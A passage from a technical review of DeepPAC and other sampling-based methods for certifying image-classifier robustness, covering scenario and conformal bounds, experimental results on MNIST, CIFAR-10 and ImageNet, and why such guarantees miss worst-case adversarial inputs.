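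After fitting these coefficients, DeepPAC ranks the squares by the Euclidean norm of their three coefficients. It fixes the coefficients of the lowest-ranked three quarters and splits each of the top 256 squares into four. The resulting 1,024 smaller squares again have 3,072 coefficients, which DeepPAC fits to a new batch of samples. Li and colleagues ran six such rounds with 20,000 samples each, then solved a linear programme for the remaining coefficients and the margin. They report using 121,600 samples in total, which leaves 1,600 for this last step.

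Stepwise splitting relies on neighbouring pixels having similar slopes. Suppose the 49 slopes in one square alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 like a chessboard. Their average is about 0.002, so DeepPAC would rank the square as unimportant and never split it. Changing the pixels in the square could then raise the score difference by only 0.1r in the surrogate but by 4.9r in the network, where r is the radius of the box. Random inputs would reveal little of this gap, because the 49 pixels' contributions mostly cancel, typically adding up to about 0.4r.

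### A margin from fresh samples

Once all the coefficients are fixed, let e(x) be the largest error |Δ̃_i(x) − Δ_i(x)| over the wrong classes. DeepPAC draws K fresh inputs and sets λ to the largest e(x) among them. This solves a scenario programme whose only unknown is λ. The table shows how many samples different fits need at ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001.

| What the sample determines | Unknowns | Simple rule | Exact sum |
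|---|---|---|---|
| All nine MNIST surrogates and λ | 7,066 | 1,414,582 | about 733,000 |
| One MNIST surrogate and λ | 786 | 158,582 | about 87,500 |
| 32 coefficients and λ | 33 | 7,982 | about 5,360 |
| λ alone | 1 | 1,582 | 688 |

For one unknown, the exact condition is (1 − ε)^K ≤ η. To prove this, let q be the smallest margin that fails on at most a fraction ε of the box. If the λ from the sample fails on more than a fraction ε, then λ is less than q, so all K sampled errors were less than q. A single random input has an error below q with probability at most 1 − ε, so all K inputs do with probability at most (1 − ε)^K.

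The proof doesn't involve the number of inputs, classes or coefficients, or the way the surrogate was fitted. The bound therefore holds for a least-squares fit, a neural network or a guessed formula, as long as the surrogate was fixed before the fresh sample was drawn. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview, similarly notes that a check on separate data can also evaluate solutions from methods other than scenario optimisation. DeepPAC could also refit any number of coefficients, since the limit on κ matters only when using the λ from the refit itself.

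The band fitted to five points of max(0, x) had a margin of 0.188 and missed 24 per cent of the interval, with errors of up to 0.294 near x = −1. There is a 99.9 per cent probability that at least one of 688 fresh inputs will fall below −0.98. The new margin λ is then between 0.283 and 0.294, and the band misses at most 1 per cent of the interval. The same inputs could certify the constant 0 as a surrogate, but its margin would be at least 0.98.

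Fitting a surrogate well usually takes more queries when the network has more inputs, and a badly fitted surrogate has a large λ. But 688 fresh samples are enough to certify that λ, whether the network has two inputs or 150,528.

When there are few unknowns, using separate samples for the fit and the check saves few queries. The two-input network from the previous section has four unknowns, for which the exact sum requires 1,302 samples. An analyst could use all 1,302 in one scenario fit, or use 614 for the fit and 688 for the margin.

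A single margin λ can be wider than necessary for most classes, because the class with the worst fit determines it. Nine separate margins would need 8,190 fresh samples by Calafiore's addition rule, or about 2,110 as one scenario programme with nine unknowns. Dividing each class's error by a typical error for that class, estimated from the earlier samples, reduces this to 688, because the largest of these ratios is the only unknown. An analyst who only wants a robustness verdict can also ignore errors where the surrogate is too high, since the test uses only the upper edge of the band.

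If the resulting λ is unsatisfactory, one can refit and try again, but this takes another fresh sample and a union bound over the attempts. The same problem arises in *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated drone races to look for a ball of starting states from which a learned controller reaches its target safely. If any sampled state in the ball fails, the method shrinks the ball and draws a new batch, repeating until a batch has no failures. The paper treats the last batch as the check and the earlier ones as part of the construction, and it leaves a guarantee for the whole loop to future work. If the loop has at most M rounds, a union bound gives such a guarantee, since the chance of accepting a bad ball is then at most Mη.

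### Tolerance limits and conformal prediction

Statisticians call a limit of this kind a tolerance limit: it is computed from a sample and covers a stated share of a population with stated confidence. The limit need not be the largest sampled value. If the analyst drops the k largest errors and uses the next one as λ, the band becomes narrower but misses more of the box. Calafiore gives the exact result for errors with a continuous distribution:

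P(V > ε) = Σ C(K, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(K−i), with i running from 0 to k,

where V is again the fraction of the box on which the band fails. Its average is (k + 1)/(K + 1).

This is the sum from the scenario theorem with k + 1 in place of d. Fitting d unknowns to a sample therefore gives the same reliability bound as checking a fixed surrogate on a fresh sample of the same size and dropping the d − 1 largest errors. For example, fitting 32 coefficients and λ (d = 33) to 8,000 samples gives the same bound as checking a fixed surrogate on 8,000 fresh samples and dropping the 32 largest errors.

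Split conformal prediction also fits a model on one part of the data and calibrates it on the rest. Each calibration point gets a score that measures how badly the model fits that point. The method sorts these scores and uses one of them as the limit, as *PCA-DDReach* (2025) explains. If the score is e(x), this limit is λ.

However, conformal prediction usually gives a weaker guarantee than a PAC bound. The error at a new input falls within the limit with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over random draws of the calibration samples. With 688 samples and α = 0.01, conformal prediction drops the five largest errors. The band then misses 0.87 per cent of the box on average, but the chance that it misses more than 1 per cent is nearly a third. A PAC guarantee at ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001 allows only a 0.1 per cent chance of this, so with 688 samples the analyst can't drop any errors.

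O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, derive both guarantees from the scenario programme with one unknown. The average of V gives the usual conformal guarantee, and its full distribution gives the PAC version, which they call calibration conditional. If conformal prediction and scenario optimisation use the same scores and drop the same number of them, they give the same λ and the same distribution of V. Conversely, they use conformal prediction to recover the average violation d/(K + 1) for fully supported scenario programmes.

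The average guarantee requires only that the data be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, while the exact distribution of V requires independent draws. Sampling a box with a sound random-number generator satisfies both requirements.

### Discarding the largest errors

The simple rule requires 1,582 samples to certify λ alone, more than twice as many as necessary. An analyst who has already drawn that many can use the exact sum to drop the four largest errors while keeping ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001. This can narrow the band considerably if a few inputs have unusually large errors. Any dropped input that the network misclassifies is still an adversarial example.

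The number of errors to drop must be chosen before seeing the errors. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that Lin and Bansal, in an earlier paper, chose this number after observing all the samples, so the bound they used did not apply.

Discarding is more complicated when the sample also determines the surrogate, because removing a sample changes the fit. The established bound for removing k samples from a problem with d unknowns is

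P(V > ε) ≤ C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(K, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(K−i), with i running from 0 to k + d − 1.

It requires the final solution to violate all the discarded constraints. *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2022) removes the factor in front of the sum and drops this requirement. Its procedure solves the problem, removes d samples, including all those that determine the solution, and repeats. The procedure assumes the problem is not degenerate, and it can't remove samples one at a time.

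When Campi and Garatti's strip from earlier is fitted to all 1,650 points, the chance that it misses more than 1 per cent of the distribution is about 10⁻⁵. If we remove the three points that determine the strip and fit it again, the older bound on this chance is 0.0093, while Romao and colleagues' bound is 0.00093. The extra factor in the older bound is 10 here, but it equals 1 when there is only one unknown, so it doesn't loosen the bound when we drop errors from a fresh sample.

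### Counting support constraints

The number of unknowns is only an upper limit on the number of support constraints. In the "wait-and-judge" approach, the analyst solves the scenario programme, counts the support constraints and calculates ε from that count. Shang and You (2019), in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, prove a general theorem from which one can derive such a bound. For s support constraints among K samples, ε is the solution between 0 and 1 of

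(η/(K + 1)) × Σ C(j, s)(1 − ε)^(j−s) = C(K, s)(1 − ε)^(K−s), with j running from s to K.

For the refit with 33 unknowns and 8,000 samples, at η = 0.001, the exact sum gives ε = 0.67 per cent before the fit. The wait-and-judge bound is 0.36 per cent if ten samples support the solution and 0.78 per cent if the maximum of 33 do. The latter is worse than the bound available before the fit because the formula has to cover every number of support samples that might have occurred.

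The approach is most useful when a problem isn't fully supported or when data are scarce, according to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)*. A minimax fit for one class usually has as many support constraints as unknowns, so the approach would help little there. The joint fit for several classes could have fewer support constraints than unknowns, because one class determines λ.

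Shang and You assume that the support constraints alone would give the same solution as the full sample. This assumption fails in the exactly affine case described earlier, which has no support constraints. *Improved Compression Bounds for Scenario Decision Making* (2025) describes a newer wait-and-judge bound that doesn't need the assumption. The bound uses the number of samples needed to reproduce the solution, which can range from zero to the size of the full sample.

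An analyst can't use a bound that depends on the outcome to choose the number of queries in advance. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) also gives a bound that can be used before any data are collected. This bound replaces the observed count with an upper limit, which for a convex problem can be the number of unknowns.

### Fixing the margin and counting failures

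In a validation test, also called the holdout method, the analyst fixes the surrogate and λ, draws M fresh inputs and counts how many fall outside the band. The analyst then uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to calculate ε from this count. If each input independently fell outside the band with probability ε, the probability of a count this low or lower would be η.

A simpler alternative, the Chernoff bound, adds √(ln(1/η)/(2M)) to the observed failure rate. In Shang and You's example, with 10 failures among 100 inputs and η = 10⁻⁶, the Chernoff bound is 36 per cent and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 30 per cent. The gap is proportionally larger when there are no failures. For 688 inputs without a failure and η = 0.001, the bounds are 7.1 and 1.0 per cent respectively.

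A validation test suits robustness verdicts because the surrogate's maximum determines how large λ can be while the network still passes. The surrogate for the two-input network had a maximum of −10.51, so the network passes with any λ below 10.51. Suppose the analyst fixes λ = 10.5 and draws 6,905 fresh inputs. The band fails only in a tiny triangle at the corner (1, −1), so almost certainly none of the inputs will fall there. The verdict then holds at ε = 0.001 instead of 0.01, although the tie at the corner remains.

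Counting failures after the draw is legitimate here because λ was fixed beforehand. Conformal prediction normally requires the error rate to be set in advance. To allow it to be set after the failures are counted, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, require the guarantee to hold for all K + 1 possible failure counts at once, which leaves a significance level of η/(K + 1) for each. With 688 samples, no failures and η = 0.001, this raises the bound from 1.0 to 1.9 per cent. They also point out that, of the three methods they compare, only scenario optimisation uses the same data to learn the model and supply the guarantee.

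Shang and You's theorem gives a bound that uses both the number of support constraints and the number of validation failures. This helps when a solver can't handle all the available samples, because the rest can be used for validation. The bound is never higher than the wait-and-judge bound they start from. They tested it on controllers for the sideways motion of an aircraft. With few validation samples, the bound depended mainly on the number of support constraints and was much better than one from validation alone, while with many samples it depended mainly on the validation results.

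### Surrogates that are not affine

Since the fresh-sample bound holds for any surrogate, researchers can use more flexible ones. *QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a small neural network to stand in for an entire self-driving system in a traffic simulator. The network takes 12 settings, such as another car's speed, the fog and the height of the sun, and predicts the smallest distance between the self-driving car and other road users during the simulation. The car has to stay at least 0.2 metres from them.

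The surrogate has two hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The scenario theorem doesn't cover the fit of such a surrogate, but it can certify a margin measured afterwards. The system is safe according to this test if the surrogate minus λ is at least 0.2 everywhere in the space of settings. This is harder to check for a ReLU surrogate than for an affine one, and Li, Qin and colleagues use a type of formal verification tool that would be hard to apply to the full driving system.

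The method starts with 1,000 simulations and trains the surrogate in up to six rounds. After each round, it adds 80 random settings, 20 near the surrogate's worst errors, and 10 where the surrogate predicts extreme distances. If the test still fails, the method splits the space in half along the parameter that most influences the surrogate's predictions, and each half can be split once more. The test uses ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001.

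The driving system, Interfuser, passed over the whole space in one version of an emergency-braking scenario and one version of a scenario where it follows a pedestrian. In the other version of each, it passed only in part of the space. For emergency braking, it passed when the sun was restricted to the upper half of its range, which reduced λ from 8.21 to 1.32. With λ = 8.21, the surrogate would have to predict a distance of at least 8.41 metres everywhere for the system to pass. Li, Qin and colleagues also found real counterexamples in several other scenarios. Unusually large margins led them to odd behaviour, such as the car stopping unexpectedly in the middle of the road.

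The settings added near large errors or extreme predictions can help train the surrogate, but they can't be used to certify λ because they aren't uniform random draws. Repeated testing also lowers the confidence. Two rounds of splitting give up to seven regions, so running six tests in each means up to 42 tests. If every test uses a fresh sample, the union bound gives a joint confidence of at least 95.8 per cent. The error rates don't add up this way, because the final regions don't overlap. If each final region is safe on 99 per cent of its volume, then 99 per cent of the whole space is safe.

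*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) combines surrogates with conformal bounds for segmentation networks, which assign a label to every pixel. It includes a smaller test, taken from Hashemi and colleagues, on a ReLU network with 60 hidden layers, 784 inputs and two outputs. The task is to enclose the outputs for inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, using 10,000 training samples and 200,000 calibration samples.

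This test sets the limit at the 199,998th smallest calibration score, dropping the two largest. By the order-statistic formula, the chance that the resulting set misses more than 0.01 per cent of inputs is about 5 in 10 million. The test compares a direct method with one that uses a surrogate. Both have this guarantee, and the surrogate method gave the more accurate set. But uniform draws from such a large space look like visual noise, so the guarantee would be weak evidence of how this network behaves on real pictures.

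## What the experiments found

In 2021, Li and colleagues tested DeepPAC on 20 networks: twelve for MNIST, six for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. The networks ranged from about 45,000 to 58 million parameters. They ran the tests on a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card and published their code and data.

### Robustness radii for handwritten digits

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tried to find the largest radius at which a network is locally robust around a given image. Exact tools could not compute this radius for these networks, so the team bounded it from below with ERAN, a formal verification tool, and from above with projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks. If ERAN proves robustness up to 3 brightness steps and PGD first finds a misclassified image at 20, the true radius is at least 3 and less than 20.

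They then used DeepPAC and PROVERO, the pass-or-fail tester, to estimate the radius by binary search, with ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001. DeepPAC's estimates mostly fell between the two limits. PROVERO's were far larger, in most cases over 100 of the 255 brightness steps, which was above radii at which PGD had found adversarial examples.

Whether DeepPAC is more accurate than PROVERO, as Li and colleagues conclude, depends on what one wants to measure. PROVERO searches for the largest radius at which only a small fraction of the box is misclassified, and Baluta and colleagues caution that this differs from the distance to the nearest adversarial example. PROVERO can correctly report a radius of 100 even if PGD succeeds at 20, because random inputs are seldom close to the adversarial examples that PGD finds. As a measure of PAC robustness, DeepPAC is inaccurate because its radii are far too small.

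PROVERO's radii can still show which images are easier to attack. Baluta and colleagues compared them with the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded, using 25 images for each of 38 networks. The average correlation was 0.86, but only 0.58 for Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network.

An estimate between the two limits can still be wrong. With limits of 3 and 20, a DeepPAC estimate of 12 would count as a success even if there were an adversarial example at 8. The limits can also be far apart. In Baluta and colleagues' own MNIST tests, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs at radii above 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps.

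PGD's limit may be too high as well. Li and colleagues used the default settings of a software library, which take 40 steps, each 3.3 per cent of the radius. A pixel can therefore move by at most 1.32 times the radius, but the box is twice the radius wide. If the attack began at a random point, about a third of the pixels could not have reached the edge it was moving them towards. A stronger attack might lower the upper limit and leave some of DeepPAC's estimates above it. Li and colleagues don't say how many estimates were already outside the limits.

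DeepPAC's radii ranked the networks plausibly. For 24 of 25 images, the radius was larger on a convolutional network than on a small fully connected one. For 21 images, it was larger still on a convolutional network trained with a defence against attacks.

Li and colleagues also compared the radii with the DeepGini index, which measures how unsure the network is about the original image. Unsure predictions should be easier to overturn, so the correlation should be negative. On the four MNIST networks with defences, the correlation was between −0.65 and −0.74 for DeepPAC, −0.61 and −0.68 for ERAN, and −0.39 and −0.52 for PROVERO. On the other eight networks, PROVERO had the strongest correlation five times and DeepPAC twice. This is weak support for DeepPAC, especially since a network can be confident about an image and still be easy to fool.

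### Small colour photographs

For three CIFAR-10 networks, Li and colleagues measured the share of 100 images that passed at radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8 brightness steps. ERAN verified almost no images at a radius of 4 or more. PROVERO's pass rate barely changed with the radius and exceeded the upper limit implied by PGD's results. DeepPAC's rate again lay between those of ERAN and PGD.

They then varied DeepPAC's settings on three larger CIFAR-10 networks, using five images and refitting 50 coefficients each time. The table shows the average of the 15 radii for each setting. The second-phase sample sizes follow from their formula.

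| ε | η | Second-phase samples | Average radius, 20,000 first-phase samples | Average radius, 5,000 first-phase samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 11,582 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,159 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10,661 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

Changing ε and η made almost no difference. With 20,000 first-phase samples, 13 of the 15 radii were identical in all three settings, and the other two moved by one brightness step.

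Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the affine model fits well. Another likely reason is that the largest error in a sample grows slowly with the sample size. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of 11,582 is typically only about 18 per cent above the largest of 1,159. The margin λ therefore changes little, and the slopes from the first phase largely determine the result. Accepting errors on 10 per cent of the box gives almost the same radius as accepting them on 1 per cent, so readers can tell little from the radius about how rare the errors are.

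The number of first-phase samples mattered more. At ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, reducing it from 20,000 to 5,000 lowered 11 of the 15 radii, usually by one step and at most by three. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so 5,000 samples don't determine the slopes precisely. Noise in the slopes tends to increase the sum of their absolute values, which raises the surrogate's maximum and makes the test harder to pass. Using more than 20,000 samples might have given even larger radii.

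### ImageNet photographs

The largest test used two versions of ResNet-50 at a radius of 4 brightness steps. Network A was adversarially trained against PGD attacks with a radius of 4 steps, and network B against attacks with a radius of 8. Li and colleagues checked 50 images from a ten-class subset, using a separate surrogate for each wrong class. They checked another 50 from the full 1,000 classes, using a single surrogate for the largest score difference. Each image took 121,600 samples.

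| Test | Network | Images that passed | Average seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | A | 30 of 50 | 1,752 |
| 10 classes | B | 29 of 50 | 1,747 |
| 1,000 classes | A | 10 of 50 | 782 |
| 1,000 classes | B | 6 of 50 | 778 |

In the ten-class test, PGD found an adversarial example for only one image on each network. At least 19 images on network A and 20 on network B therefore neither passed DeepPAC's check nor had an adversarial example that PGD could find. With 1,000 classes, at least 40 of the 50 images on each network did not pass DeepPAC's check.

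Fifty images is also a small sample. If it is random, 30 passes are compatible with a true pass rate of about 45 to 74 per cent. Network B passed fewer images than A in both tests, although it was trained against larger attacks, but the differences are too small to show which network is more robust.

Formal verification was much harder to apply at this scale. Li and colleagues cite an average of 1,021 seconds for the fastest version of ERAN to verify a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a powerful data-centre graphics card. Baluta and colleagues report that ERAN timed out on all five of their ImageNet networks.

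Li and colleagues quote PROVERO's average sample counts as 737,297 on VGG16 and 722,979 on VGG19, two older ImageNet networks, which is about six times as many as DeepPAC used. They also quote running times of 2,209 and 2,169 seconds for PROVERO. Each time is within three seconds of Baluta and colleagues' sample count multiplied by their 0.003 seconds per sample, so Li and colleagues probably calculated the times without running PROVERO again.

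The two sets of figures are hard to compare. DeepPAC ran on a larger network with a slower graphics card, which makes its time more impressive, but the regions also differed. Baluta and colleagues' ImageNet tests used Euclidean balls with radii up to 14/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each value at a typical point in the largest ball differs from the original by less than 0.04 of a brightness step, compared with an average of 2 steps in Li and colleagues' box.

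Pass-or-fail testing does not always require many samples, despite PROVERO's high counts. At ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, 688 inputs are enough if all of them pass.

### The Baidu image-recognition service

Baidu's service was the only system in the evaluation whose weights Li and colleagues did not have. With 49,600 queries at a radius of 5 brightness steps, DeepPAC could not verify the dandelion picture discussed earlier, which Baidu used to illustrate the service. But the input that maximised the surrogate was a real adversarial example, and the score for "sky" minus the score for "dandelion" rose from −0.158 in the original picture to +0.170 in the adversarial one. In both pictures the two scores add up to more than 1, so they can't be softmax probabilities over competing classes.

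This result concerns a single picture. Li and colleagues also did not run a query-only attack, so we don't know whether one would have found an adversarial example with far fewer than 49,600 queries.

### Later comparisons

There seems to be no independent replication of DeepPAC's evaluation. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats the original comparison without new tests, and states that DeepPAC achieves a larger verification radius than methods such as ERAN and PROVERO. This is correct for ERAN, but PROVERO's radii were much larger than DeepPAC's. Zhang and colleagues adapted DeepPAC to pedestrian prediction because the models' size and random outputs make traditional verification difficult. Their work shows that the method can be used in another field, but it doesn't check the original radii.

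*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer competitor to PROVERO, studies whether a compiler, which translates a network into faster code for a particular chip, changes the network's predictions. Its method also draws random inputs and counts failures, but it uses a single test that can stop early instead of PROVERO's series of tests. PROVERO has to divide its allowed chance of error among its tests, and it uses looser bounds.

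In radius searches on four settings, PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as the new method from Li, Zhang and colleagues, and gave a weaker guarantee. When the failure rate is slightly above the threshold, PROVERO may answer yes or no, while Li and Zhang's team count either answer as an error and limit how often such errors can happen. More efficient pass-or-fail testing weakens DeepPAC's claim to need fewer samples, but it would not bring PROVERO's large radii down to DeepPAC's.

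### Methods that use the weights

ERAN is no longer a good guide to what formal verification can do. Many current tools build on CROWN, which also encloses the network's output between affine functions. CROWN calculates these functions from the network's weights, so its bounds hold for every input in the box, though they may be loose.

The looseness comes from the ranges these tools calculate for each neuron. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example network with two inputs and two hidden layers. Its true output lies between −33 and about 18.9. Passing ranges from layer to layer gives −56 to 32, because this method treats each neuron as if it could take its extreme values independently of the others.

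Marzari and colleagues replaced the guaranteed ranges of the hidden neurons with ranges estimated from random inputs. The narrower ranges led to tighter affine bounds, but the result holds only with a stated confidence. At 99 per cent confidence or more, they certified radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers. They also obtained answers for some competition problems that leading formal tools had left undecided.

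Sampling random inputs can badly underestimate a neuron's range, as the earlier single-neuron example showed. Marzari and colleagues try to correct for this with extreme value theory, which estimates how far the true extremes may lie beyond the sampled ones. They present their method as a complement to formal proof, since the two give fundamentally different guarantees.

Other researchers use the weights to bound the probability of a failure. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) check whether a network is right with probability at least 95 per cent when its input has Gaussian noise. Their method splits the problem according to whether a ReLU's input is negative, which tightens the bounds because that ReLU is exactly affine in each half. It then adds up the probabilities of the pieces and continues until the total shows whether the network meets the 95 per cent threshold.

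For ReLU networks, this process is certain to reach the right answer eventually if the probabilities of the pieces are exact. With a limit of 120 seconds per problem, the better of two versions solved every problem on several small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but only 57 per cent on the widest convolutional MNIST network and 33 per cent on the largest convolutional CIFAR-10 network. On the benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, its success rate ranged from 48 per cent, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to 100 per cent.

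Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities of the pieces by random sampling because exact calculation was slow. Their answers therefore also have a chance of error, which they put below 1 in 10,000 for nearly all problems. If that chance is acceptable, black-box testing can take much less computation. Testing 180 noisy inputs without a failure establishes the same 95 per cent threshold at that confidence, whatever the size of the network. Using the weights is more valuable when the required failure rate is very small or when sampling error is unacceptable.

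*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random inputs only to decide where to divide the input space into boxes, so its final answer has no sampling error. CROWN then tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and leaves the box undecided if it can't. The probabilities of the safe and unsafe boxes can be calculated exactly, and together they give an interval that must contain the true probability of safe behaviour.

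For one collision-avoidance network with five inputs, the method took 47 seconds and showed that the network is safe with probability at least 98.5 per cent. For another, it proved that at least 2.8 per cent of inputs, weighted by probability, are unsafe. The intervals for the nine networks tested were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide.

For networks that control a rocket landing, which have nine inputs, the intervals were between 8 and 65 points wide. The difference is partly because the method stopped dividing boxes earlier in the rocket tests. But Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which is 784 for an MNIST digit.

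## What the bound leaves open about the worst input

The PAC guarantee does not cover a fraction ε of the box, and that fraction can contain an adversarial example even when the surrogate fits every sample exactly.

### A corner that no sample reaches

Take a classifier with 784 inputs and two classes. Let u be the average of (x_j − x̂_j)/r over all the inputs, so that u is 0 at the centre of the box, −1 at one corner and 1 at the opposite corner. Let the score difference be

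Δ(x) = −1 + 0.5u + 4·max(0, u − 0.5).

Two ReLU neurons can compute this inside the box. Δ is exactly affine wherever u is at most 0.5. Random inputs almost always fall in that region because the upward and downward changes cancel in the average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, shows that a uniform draw has u above 0.5 with probability less than 10⁻⁴².

A minimax fit to a few thousand samples therefore returns −1 + 0.5u with λ = 0. The fit's largest value is −0.5, so the robustness test passes. But the network's score difference is +1.5 at the corner where u = 1, and the network misclassifies every input with u of 2/3 or more. The scenario theorem still holds, because the band fails on far less than 1 per cent of the box.

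An attacker can choose inputs instead of drawing them uniformly. After 785 finite-difference queries, the attacker knows that every slope is positive and can use the next query to test the corner where inputs are misclassified. Uniform sampling would need more than 10⁷⁵ draws on average to hit a misclassified input.

The analyst could find this corner just as easily, because it is also where the surrogate is largest. A small change to the network prevents that: u inside the maximum is replaced with v, an average in which half of the inputs count with the opposite sign. At the corner where the surrogate is largest, v is 0, and a query returns −0.5, exactly as predicted. At the corner where v = 1, u is 0 and Δ is +1. Gradient attacks would probably miss this corner too, because the extra neuron is inactive almost everywhere and contributes nothing to the gradient when inactive. Ordinary training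 may rarely produce such a neuron, but anyone who builds a network can add one deliberately.

### How far the worst corner lies from the samples

The example is extreme, but the distance between the samples and the worst corner is typical of images. A coordinate drawn uniformly from an interval of half-width r has variance r²/3. The coordinates are independent, so an affine score with slopes c has standard deviation

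r‖c‖₂/√3,

where ‖c‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. The maximum lies r‖c‖₁ above the value at the centre. Dividing one by the other gives √3·‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂ standard deviations, whatever the radius.

| Slopes | Distance from centre to maximum, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One input matters | 1.7 |
| 2 equal slopes | 2.4 |
| 32 equal slopes, the rest zero | 9.8 |
| 784 slopes drawn from a bell curve | about 39 |
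| 784 equal slopes | 48 |
| 150,528 equal slopes | 672 |

With 784 equal slopes, the highest of 10,000 samples is typically a little under four standard deviations above the centre, or 8 per cent of the way to the maximum. At ε = 0.01, the band could fail at every input more than 2.3 standard deviations above the centre and the theorem would still hold. The robustness test evaluates the surrogate at the maximum, 48 standard deviations above the centre, which is an extrapolation that the bound doesn't cover.

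The same ratio applies to errors in the slopes. If the network is exactly affine but each of the surrogate's 784 slopes is off by the same amount, the error is also an affine function. The largest error among 688 fresh samples is typically about 3.3 standard deviations, so the error at the worst corner is about 15 times λ. The margin can therefore be far too small at that corner even when the network has no curvature or kinks.

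This geometry also explains why pass-or-fail tests accept much larger radii. Suppose an affine classifier with 784 equal slopes first fails at a radius of 5 brightness steps. This failure is at a corner of the box, where the output is about 48 standard deviations from its value at the centre. Uniform noise causes errors on 1 per cent of the box when the zero level is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre value, which happens at a radius 48/2.33, or about 21, times as large. The classifier is therefore PAC robust at ε = 0.01 up to about 104 steps, while the surrogate's test would put the limit at 5 because it checks the corner. Real slopes are uneven, which makes the ratio smaller, but PROVERO's radii were larger than DeepPAC's for the same reason.

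### Random and adversarial perturbations

Several researchers have studied this gap between random and worst-case perturbations. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), with an allowed error rate of 1 per cent, a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerated uniform random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie, is nearly flat. To alter the label of such a classifier, a change in a random direction must be about √m times as long as the smallest adversarial change, where m is the number of input values and length is Euclidean. For an ImageNet photograph, √m is 388.

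They also considered an attacker who can search only a randomly chosen k-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional input space. The smallest harmful change in that subspace is about √(m/k) times as large as the smallest one overall, so an attacker confined to 1 per cent of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as large. On four image networks, the average ratio measured at 1 per cent was 4 to 10 per cent above the prediction. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore still be dangerous if an attacker chooses a small part of it.

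In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) studied noise drawn uniformly from the box. For a linear classifier, they showed that the radius at which this noise causes errors exceeds the adversarial radius by a factor of order ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂. This factor grows like √m for typical slopes and is of order one if only one input matters. They also tested a version of the formula on VGG-19, using 200 ImageNet photographs and an error rate of 1.5 per cent. With a constant they had set on a linear digit classifier, the formula gives a ratio of about 158 for the box. They report that its predictions were accurate for all the noise shapes they tried.

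Fawzi's and Franceschi's teams predict the effect of random noise from the distance to the boundary, which they find with an attack on deep networks. DeepPAC does the reverse, predicting the distance to the boundary from random noise, so the teams' results don't justify the surrogate's extrapolation.

The first network above shows why the direction matters. Its decision boundary is the flat surface u = 2/3, so it meets the flatness condition. Given the distance to that boundary, the theory correctly predicts that random noise becomes harmful at a radius about 21 times as large. But the surrogate −1 + 0.5u reaches zero at u = 2, three times as far away as the boundary, because the score doesn't rise at a steady rate on the way there, even though the boundary is flat.

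The evidence for flatness in real networks also comes mostly from random directions. Curvature is hard to estimate numerically in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the input space, each containing the adversarial direction and a random one. The slices showed very little bending except where several classes meet, but they don't rule out a sharp bend in a direction that no slice contained.

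### Two readings of the surrogate's radii

Li and colleagues argue that placing the PAC guarantee on a model, instead of on pass-or-fail results, gives a "more faithful and accurate" evaluation. There is a good case for this when the network is close to affine throughout the box, because the sum of the absolute slopes then gives nearly the right worst value, and the surrogate can reveal an adversarial corner that no practical amount of uniform testing would reach.

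The objection is that the theorem contributes nothing to this accuracy. Its guarantee is the same whether the network is affine all the way to the corner or jumps just before it. The surrogate's radii resemble those of attacks because of the term r‖c‖₁, which is right at the corner only if the network stays nearly affine on the way there.

Li and colleagues also say that, for fixed ε and η, a smaller λ indicates that PAC-model robustness is closer to strict local robustness. The example above shows that this is not always true, since λ is zero and the network is not locally robust. A small λ shows that the surrogate is accurate where the samples fell. It is evidence about the corners only if there is a separate reason to expect the surrogate to be equally accurate there.

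Strong adversarial training may give a reason to trust the extrapolation, since it makes the loss much closer to linear. The extrapolation is therefore more credible for networks trained this way than for ordinary ones. It seems fairest to treat the surrogate's radius as an estimate of the adversarial radius, since the PAC guarantee covers only the weaker claim about most of the box.

### From most inputs to every input

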